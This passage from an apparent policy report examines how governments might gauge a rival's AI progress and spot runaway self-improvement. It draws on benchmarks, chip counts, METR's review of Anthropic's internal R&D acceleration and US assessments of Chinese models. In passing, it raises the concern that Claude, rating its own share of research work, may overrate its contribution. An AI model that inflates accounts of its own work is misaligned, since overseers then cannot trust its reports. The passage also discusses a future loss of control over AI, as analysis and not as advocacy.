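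Staff are a little harder to count than chips, though job advertisements and published papers help. The total staff of leading American developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, but this figure includes salespeople and lawyers, and a government would want to know the number of researchers. A headcount also becomes harder to interpret as AI takes over the work. If B's largest developer stops hiring researchers, it may be running out of money, or it may no longer need them.

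Market prices give indirect evidence of AI self-improvement. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute would become more expensive if algorithms were improving much faster than the supply of chips was growing, and thinks prices might be rising. But prices would also rise if more customers wanted to use chatbots. A rival that keeps its best systems for its own researchers would also leave less evidence in the market.

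### Released models

As soon as a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it, usually with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines 37 of these into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd thinks an upward bend in such scores would be the clearest sign of an acceleration. Epoch sees such a bend starting in early 2024, although Todd recalls many people saying at the time that the usual way of training models had reached its limits.

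Benchmarks quickly stop distinguishing better models from good ones, because both score near the maximum. Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute at Stanford University, finds that models now reach top scores within months on tests that their designers expected to last for years. One benchmark tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

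METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" has no maximum score, but measuring it requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and said this was about as much as it could measure without new tasks. A government would most want to use the measure on models at about this level, but the existing tasks might not show whether a rival's next model had a horizon of 20 hours or 60.

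A developer may also hide its progress by keeping its best model to itself, or exaggerate it by training a model specially for well-known tests. The products may even be the wrong thing to examine. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that customers pay for. Computers tend to improve fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. A rival's AI could therefore get rapidly better at AI research while the rival's chatbots improved at their usual pace and its economy hardly changed.

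Anthropic says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies.

### Models that only their developer uses

Internal deployment means a developer uses a model inside its own organisation before or without releasing it. Automated AI research would happen there, and outsiders see almost nothing of it. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* could report this figure only because Anthropic published it. From outside, the chips that run such agents look like the chips used to serve customers.

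In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. They may well be right, but a share that has grown 100-fold cannot have started above 1 per cent. The rise could have been from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would mean quite different things.

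If outsiders can study only released models, their information is also out of date, and the delay matters more when progress is fast. Suppose both developers in the table release their models six months after finishing them. After five years, the slowing developer's software is 16 times better than at the start, and outsiders see software that is 13 times better. The runaway developer's software is 183 times better, but outsiders see software that is only 79 times better, so they underestimate the improvement by more than half.

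The developer may not know exactly what its model can do either. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that new abilities can surprise the people who build a model, and that dangers can arise during training or internal use. A spy inside the rival's laboratory would therefore be very useful, but could not rely on the developer to know everything the model can do.

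### Algorithms and the return to research

Nobody measures algorithmic progress directly, even at American companies. Researchers estimate how much better a new model is, estimate how much of the gain came from extra compute, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Suppose that matching a rival's newest model with last year's methods would take 12 times last year's compute. If the rival used four times last year's compute, its algorithms became three times as efficient. If it used only twice as much, they became six times as efficient. Analysts who overestimate how many chips a rival has will therefore tend to underestimate its algorithmic progress.

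Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of how much efficiency improves each year across the whole process of building a model, one of 3.5 times and the other of 10 times. The second estimate is nearly three times the first, whereas the slowing and runaway developers in the table differed by only about a fifth after two years.

The hardest quantity to observe is the return to research, the ratio of k to b. In principle, an estimator can calculate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the ratio is 1. But research effort combines people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, and an estimator needs to know how much the developer spends on each. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the last, even for American companies. The calculation also assumes steady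 progress, so it would become unreliable when a runaway process began.

They still attempt a rough calculation for the leading developers. They ask how much research productivity rises as models improve, instead of assuming that research effort is proportional to A. They find that, with a return to research of 1, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch's index raises a developer's research productivity by 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out at roughly 9 per cent a point. So on these figures AI was speeding up research, but not enough for progress to sustain itself.

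This conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, which is uncertain. If it grows tenfold a year, the higher of the two estimates, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent a point, and the same 9 per cent is enough for runaway improvement. The conclusion could also be wrong in the other direction, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and effort may have grown faster than they assume. If the published data can put well-studied American companies on either side of the threshold, data on a secretive rival are unlikely to show which side it is on.

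In a note published by METR (2026), two members of the same team say that the most uncertain link is the extent to which more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line, because adding agents and compute to a problem produces more and more repetition. In the model, this means that k is low. Everything outsiders have observed so far is consistent with both views.

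### What developers know about themselves

AI developers know much more about their own work than any foreign government does, yet they are still unsure how much AI is accelerating it. Anthropic has published more than most, but the measures of its progress differ widely.

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | More code is not the same as more progress |
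| Engineers' own estimate of their productivity | About 4 times with AI | People judge their own speed badly |
| Research work that Claude "leads" | 26 per cent in August 2026, under 1 per cent in February | Claude did the rating |
| Pace of improvement on benchmarks | About twice that of a year earlier | May hold only for clearly specified tasks |

The amount of code is the easiest of these to count and probably the least informative. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. If writing code takes up 40 per cent of a research project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 60 per cent as long as before.

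The engineers' estimates come from surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. A 2025 study by METR researchers found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

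The 26 per cent comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from 0 to 5 from Epoch AI, which has also rated more than sixty kinds of AI research task. At level 4, "leads", the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it chooses the problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without anyone's help. Claude did none of the measured work at level 5, but it did more than 90 per cent at level 3, "collaborates", or above.

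To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, many of them subcategories of others. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). An AI system may well overrate its own contribution, or share its developer's idea of what counts as leading the work.

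The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is also less dramatic than it looks, because the figure counts tasks that have reached level 4. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have been enough to raise them all to it. The figure doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, either. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and helped with nothing else, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

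The benchmark figure comes from METR, which had more access than any foreign intelligence service could expect. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. According to AP, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself.

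This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is real, but it does not show that the feedback is runaway. Anthropic may also have added researchers and chips for experiments. METR warned that the speed-up might apply only to tasks a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look faster than it was. METR's staff disagreed on some points.

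Most readers cannot check the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

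### No equivalent of a test explosion

American analysts misjudged the Soviet bomb programme for years, but radioactive dust on an aircraft's filters settled the question in three weeks. Runaway AI self-improvement would produce no such evidence. In the model, it begins when k overtakes b, a point at which the doubling time is neither rising nor falling. A developer could pass this point and find out only months later, when it had enough results to compare.

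Governments might look for a more visible event, such as the first AI system that does research without any people, but this could come well after a dangerous acceleration, or without one. METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In the model, AI could also do all the research while progress slows down.

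People also disagree about what counts as "recursive self-improvement". According to METR's note on the economics of self-improvement, some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, some for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for full autonomy. A rival met the first definition some time ago, but not even Anthropic had met the last as of August 2026. Two agencies could therefore agree on all the facts about a rival and still disagree about whether it had achieved recursive self-improvement.

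A developer can set its own warning line in advance, as Anthropic has done for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines whether the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 had crossed that line. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the line. METR had access to the company's private data and published its view on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

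## How governments and analysts have judged rivals' AI so far

Most public judgments about a rival's AI are only a few years old, and nearly all are American judgments about China. They come from congressional testimony, an advisory commission, government tests and private researchers. Intelligence agencies' estimates remain secret and may be better or worse.

### The claim that China is racing to general AI

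In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or beat people at every mental task. Commission member Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* notes that the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The commissioners offered no evidence for Helberg's claim, though it could still be true. They also made technical mistakes, such as calling OpenAI a model, which suggests that they did not know AI well but reveals little about China.

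Whether Helberg was right depends on whether the claim is about Chinese companies or the Chinese state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives several reasons to doubt that the state is racing to do so. China's main national plan for AI is about spreading it through industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute.

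The published plans are good evidence against an open national effort, but weak evidence against a secret one, because a government would leave a secret project out of them. The lack of centralised compute is stronger evidence, because a state project would need a great many chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Helberg seems to have overestimated what the Chinese state was doing, though it is too early to judge his claim with confidence.

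In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman was almost certainly wrong. Nine years later, no such project has come to light, and China's best models come from companies that compete fiercely with one another.

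### The surprise of DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin asserts that neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations beforehand, but he gives no source. If he is right, both governments missed something that was partly public, because DeepSeek had published a detailed paper in December 2024 on V3, the model on which it built R1.

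That paper was also the source of the claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $6 million. This was the notional cost of renting 2,048 Nvidia chips for V3's final training run. DeepSeek wrote that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people compared it with American companies' whole budgets. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterwards that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips and had spent well over $1 billion on servers. The two figures are compatible because the $6 million covers only one training run. DeepSeek has not confirmed SemiAnalysis's estimate.

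American observers had underestimated DeepSeek before it released R1, but within days of the release many of them were saying that China had caught up. This was an overestimate, because almost two years later 80,000 Hours still puts China's best models about six months behind.

A similar surprise could come from another company. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts America's three leading developers with a changing group of dozens in China. A government that followed only last year's leaders might therefore miss the next leader.

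### Counting Huawei's chips

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. In September SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

The two estimates may have covered different things. Each Ascend chip contains one or two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, which reached Huawei through intermediaries despite American export controls. An estimate of what Chinese factories could produce would leave them out, but Huawei could still turn them into finished chips. A figure for one known source can be accurate and still mislead, as with the ore surveys of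 the 1940s. Neither estimate can be checked, because Kessler did not publish his method and Huawei does not publish its output.

The number of chips also matters less than their computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. At that ratio, 800,000 Huawei chips would match 32,000 Rubins, and 200,000 would match 8,000.

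Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which a count of Huawei's output would miss. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the rented chips. The estimate appears in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

### The US government's own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models itself. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model up to then but still behind American models.

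In May 2026 CAISI put the lag of another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about eight months. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities into scores. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 13 times V4's odds of solving any given task. On a task where V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The American model closest to V4 was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

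On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI chose its nine tests before seeing the results, and two were not public, so developers could not easily train for them. V4 scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 on CAISI's private programming test, and 90 against 96 on a public science test. But V4 was also far behind on a public set of hacking problems, with 32 per cent against 71, so training for known tests cannot fully explain the uneven results. Many of the public science and mathematics tests are also too easy to separate good models.

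CAISI's eight-month estimate is probably the best-supported judgment in this record. The US government wants American AI to win, which is a reason to treat CAISI's tests with caution. But CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and its estimate is close to independent ones.

The size of the lag depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June, was about level overall with an American model from December but matched one from February at hacking. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test.

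On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios described alarm in Washington and wrote that China appeared to be rapidly erasing the American lead (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, according to The Korea Times (*As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

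A week after Kimi K3's release, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times. In tests on 41 real flaws in browser software, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

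These tests covered only cyber skills, and the testers did not convert the difference into months. K3's overall cyber score also came from a single benchmark. The results therefore do not contradict K3's high ranking for general ability, but they suggest the alarm about K3 was premature. By September, K3 had fallen to ninth place because other companies had released better models.

### Whose job it is

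The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese AI release. The proposal appears in a Chinese translation of the CNAS report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The assessment of K3 took a week and covered only one skill, so a 72-hour deadline would probably make assessments less thorough.

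No public law appears to require the intelligence agencies to produce a regular joint estimate of how close a rival is to AGI. CAISI tests foreign models under executive policy, which a president can change. The nearest legal requirement is in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee's work includes forecasting the path to AGI and considering the threat from adversaries who might use it, but it is a military planning body.

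### How many months behind

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

People also quote a smaller figure from Epoch AI for how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI earlier put the average lag at three months, and later put it at four months since January 2026. This is not quite the same as the gap between China and the United States, although most of the best open models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American.

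Estimates of how far Chinese AI models lag behind US ones can differ by months depending on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains that models rarely have identical scores, so the lag can be measured from the US model scoring just above the Chinese one, from the US model scoring just below it, or between trend lines.

Epoch AI's data put Kimi K2.6 five, seven or eight months behind US models, depending on the comparison. It scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150 more than eight months earlier. A straight line between those two scores reaches 151.6 about seven months before K2.6's release. The margin of error for K2.6's score was also wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, which came out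 that same week.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree even more. An October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence found that the Chinese lag had shrunk from 9 per cent in May to 3 per cent (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the 3 per cent gap the lowest on record. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 28 per cent below the best American model's 65.

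| Who made the estimate | When | Chinese lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | 7 months on average | Best Chinese and American models |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | 2 to 3 months | "Recent market data" |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests |
| CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | GLM-5.2 |
| CNAS, in Huxiu | 2026 | 3 to 12 months | Chinese and American AI generally |
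| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October 2026 | 3 per cent | Scores on one benchmark, LiveBench |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Up to 9 months | A projection |

The October and November figures differ because they come from different indexes and a stronger American model came out in between, not because Chinese AI became a quarter worse in seven weeks. The October figure compares DeepSeek's 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on LiveBench, while the index used in November had recently changed its methods. Converting a percentage into months also requires knowing how fast scores are rising. The nine-month figure assumes that an existing lag of three to six months will grow as Chinese developers lose access to American chips and models.

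### What released models cannot show

All these comparisons use models that developers have released or at least shown to outsiders. According to ChinaTalk, American developers often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's average lag of seven.

OpenAI's o3 is a rare case in which outsiders can measure China's lag from both a model's announcement and its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month before R1, but released it only in April 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the first Chinese model to score higher seems to have been Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. That would put China nine months behind o3's release and 13 months behind its announcement. OpenAI changed the model before releasing it, so the true lag may lie somewhere between the two. When a developer keeps a model secret,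 outsiders have no date to measure from.

The US government can ask American companies what they are holding back, but it can't ask Chinese companies, and CAISI has tested only the Chinese models that their developers chose to publish. Chinese companies have good reasons to publish, because they are competing for users and researchers. But a company whose private models had begun to speed up its research might stop publishing. It would then appear to be falling further behind when it was actually catching up.

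China's dependence on American models makes it less likely to have a large hidden lead. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive, targeted distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of better American ones, The Korea Times reports. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's advantage in compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation halves that lead. If so, a Chinese developer would find it hard to move far ahead of the models it was copying.

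This estimate rests on little evidence, and Graylin doubts that copying explains most Chinese advances. He notes that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and that developers everywhere distil one another's models.

The coming months may help settle the question. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation had shortened the Chinese lag by six months and the defences hold, the lag should grow. The November scores fit this prediction, but the United States was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed its releases for that reason, so the effects of the two measures will be hard to tell apart.

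For AI self-improvement, the most important lag is in the skills used in AI research. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks by itself. CAISI's private programming test suggests otherwise, since GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80. However, the test involves rewriting small programs in another language, which is only a small part of AI research.

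### Chinese views of American progress

Much less is known about how the Chinese government judges American AI, and some of the evidence is anecdotal. After meeting investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024, the physicist Steve Hsu described a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up within a few years if the Americans achieved anything important. His account comes from the writer Gwern's summary of Hsu's podcast, reprinted in Obsolete. Such confidence would be reasonable for most technologies, but not if the first country to automate AI research could keep increasing its lead.

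Prominent Chinese scientists also disagree with the main American approach. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, both argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. A government that accepted their view might see rapid American progress in language models as less important than Americans do. If they are wrong, it would underestimate how close the United States was to AGI.

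People who build Chinese models have sounded less confident than the state press. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin of Alibaba put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, said the gap might be widening. Both worked for companies that wanted more chips, so they had a reason to stress their disadvantage, but they also understood it better than most people did.

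Chinese readers also get a mixed picture of American opinion. Huxiu's headline on the CNAS report said that American hawks had made a rare admission that they were losing on two fronts, although the report puts China three to 12 months behind. Huxiu's editors warned that the report reflected American conjecture, not objective fact.

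## Which estimation errors would recur with AI

Several writers have compared American fears about Chinese AI with earlier fears of a German atomic bomb and a Soviet lead in missiles. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, calls the older fears the "atomic gap" and the "missile gap" and warns of an "AGI gap". He worries that well-meaning researchers will believe a rival has a serious chance, say more than 10 per cent, of reaching AGI first. They might then campaign for a crash programme even though the rival is not running one. He and Christian Ruhl repeated the warning that year in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), adding that software may be harder to verify than traditional military technology.

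Both pieces make the 1961 estimate that ended the missile gap seem more accurate than it was. They repeat a claim from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war at RAND, that the estimate was exactly four Soviet intercontinental missiles. The Soviets did have four launchers in mid-1961, but even the agencies' estimate that September was higher.

Doubting that there is a race can also be a mistake. A reader of Belfield's post replied that the argument relied on hindsight, and that a government unsure about an adversary should also weigh what would happen if its worst fears were correct. Belfield agrees that the scientists of 1939 to 1942 and the missile experts of 1957 to 1959 acted defensibly given what they knew. He finds it more striking that neither build-up stopped when better information arrived.

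The sceptics' own record on AI is mixed. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl played down talk of an "AI gap" because the United States and its allies dominated chips, important research and talent. China still has no visible lead, so they were right, but the same indicators gave little warning of how close DeepSeek would come two and a half years later.

Past estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so this section asks what caused each error and whether the same cause exists for AI. In the table, "likely" means that the cause already exists for AI, and "conditional" means that it would exist after some plausible change. Much of the evidence about AI comes from published sources, but the verdicts are untested inferences from the historical cases.

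| Error | Verdict | Probable direction | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-imaging | Likely | Overestimate of a rival's aims, underestimate of unfamiliar methods | Reliable evidence of what the rival's leaders have decided |
| Scarce input treated as a ceiling | Likely | Underestimate | Developers with few chips falling steadily further behind |
| Extrapolation from a released model | Unlikely to last | Overestimate | Rivals no longer letting outsiders run their models |
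| Extrapolation from claims about unreleased systems | Likely | Overestimate | Independent tests of those systems |
| Worst-case estimating | Conditional on officials taking runaway AI seriously | Overestimate | Estimates that keep the most likely figure separate from the highest |
| Silence read as concealment | Conditional on rivals publishing much less | Overestimate | A well-placed source inside the rival's laboratories |
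| Politicization | Likely | Usually overestimate, but it depends on who gains | Officials accepting independent findings that they and the companies dislike |

### Mirror-imaging

Analysts are most tempted to assume that a rival will act like their own side when they know a great deal about their own side's decisions and little about the rival's. American analysts can learn from companies at home how automated AI research develops, but they know much less about what Chinese leaders want from AI.

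The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) describes Western leaders as fixated on racing to build the biggest models, while Beijing treats AI as infrastructure for factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. The Cipher Brief complains that Americans mistake a varied commercial industry for a centrally planned threat. Zhipu gets over 60 per cent of its revenue from deploying AI for businesses, MiniMax gets about 70 per cent from selling access to its models abroad, and Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

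This is better evidence than the CIA had about Khrushchev's plans for his missiles. But it does not rule out a strong interest in automated research, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell AI services while automating their own research.

An analyst who assumes that China shares the American goal will probably overestimate its effort. The same habit could also make the analyst underestimate China's methods, though this is an inference that no one has yet observed. If American developers automate research with enormous models, American analysts may look for enormous models in China and overlook a company that uses many small ones.

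Chinese analysts could make similar mistakes. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which does not suggest an all-out race. An analyst in Beijing who is used to a state that steers its companies might still mistake OpenAI's plans for the US government's.

### A scarce input treated as a ceiling

Uranium ore was one of the few parts of the Soviet bomb project that American analysts could quantify, and they gave their estimate too much weight. Analysts of China's AI progress are tempted to do the same with advanced chips, because the chips are scarce in China, outsiders can roughly count them, and the US government controls much of the supply.

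Graylin argues that denying China chips will not preserve the American lead. He says the lag of China's best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its export controls. His latest figure is lower than most other estimates, and by CAISI's estimate of eight months, the lag shrank much less. Even so, if the controls had put a hard limit on Chinese progress, the lag should have grown, unless Chinese developers were still relying on chips they had bought earlier.

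Better algorithms also raise the limit on what a country can do with the chips it has. Suppose country A's analysts correctly calculate that automating AI research takes 100,000 chips, and country B has 50,000. If B's algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, which is the lower of the two estimates for leading developers, B's 50,000 chips will be enough in less than seven months, and the analysts' figure will be out of date. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

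Chip supply is still a better guide to a rival's pace than uranium ore supply was. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, whereas more ore would probably not have brought the first Soviet nuclear test forward by much. A chip shortage probably slows AI research, and analysts would be wrong only if they concluded that a slow rival could never succeed.

### Extrapolation from a display

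American analysts saw a few bombers over Moscow and forecast 700, partly because they could not inspect the factory. But anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it. After Kimi K3 alarmed Washington, government testers took only a week to show that it was well behind the best American models in cyber skills. False impressions of released models should therefore not last long.

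Claims about unreleased systems are much harder to check. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists piece cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that other countries might waste great effort trying to match them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which can be tangibly demonstrated, and describes a history of misleading claims that hid how much of the work was done by people rather than AI. A developer that wanted to seem close to runaway AI could likewise hide how much of its research people still do. A company raising money might gain from this kind of bluff, as Khrushchev did.

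Even an honest demonstration is weak evidence of what will follow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes demonstrating a capability from deploying it and from its effects on society, which may all come at different times. The Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in 1957 but had only four launchers in 1961. Similarly, if an AI system completes one research project unaided, its developer may still be unable to afford to run thousands of copies.

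A steady trend may be a better guide to AI progress than a single dramatic release. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an analysis suggesting that simply extrapolating from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, could have predicted how good DeepSeek's R1 would be. The analysis was written after R1's release, so its author already knew the answer. Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress.

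### Worst-case estimating

Cold War estimators leaned towards high figures because they thought an underestimate could lose a war, while an overestimate would only waste money. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that states assume the worst when they cannot tell whether a rival's new technology is defensive. She thinks AI makes this worse because it has no visible indicators comparable to missile counts.

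A worst-case figure for AI could also be much further from the truth than the bomber forecast, which was too high by a factor of less than five. In the model of self-improvement, the runaway developer's software is about 11 times as good as the slowing developer's after five years. Analysts who could not tell which path a rival was on, and reported the higher figure to be safe, might overestimate its software by that factor.

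But officials won't ask for a worst-case estimate until they take runaway AI seriously. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. As long as they do, governments are more likely to underestimate a rival. A surprise could then lead them to overestimate it, as the surprises of 1949 and 1991 did.

Analysts may also have less reason to regard an overestimate as the safe mistake. Rendall and colleagues argue that a needless race could end with people losing control of AI, which would be far worse than wasted money.

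### Silence read as concealment

In 2002, analysts mistook a lack of evidence for good concealment because Iraq had badly surprised them in 1991 and had often lied, and because they had no trusted source in its government. Analysts of Chinese AI have few such gaps in evidence to misread at present, because the leading companies tend to release their models quickly.

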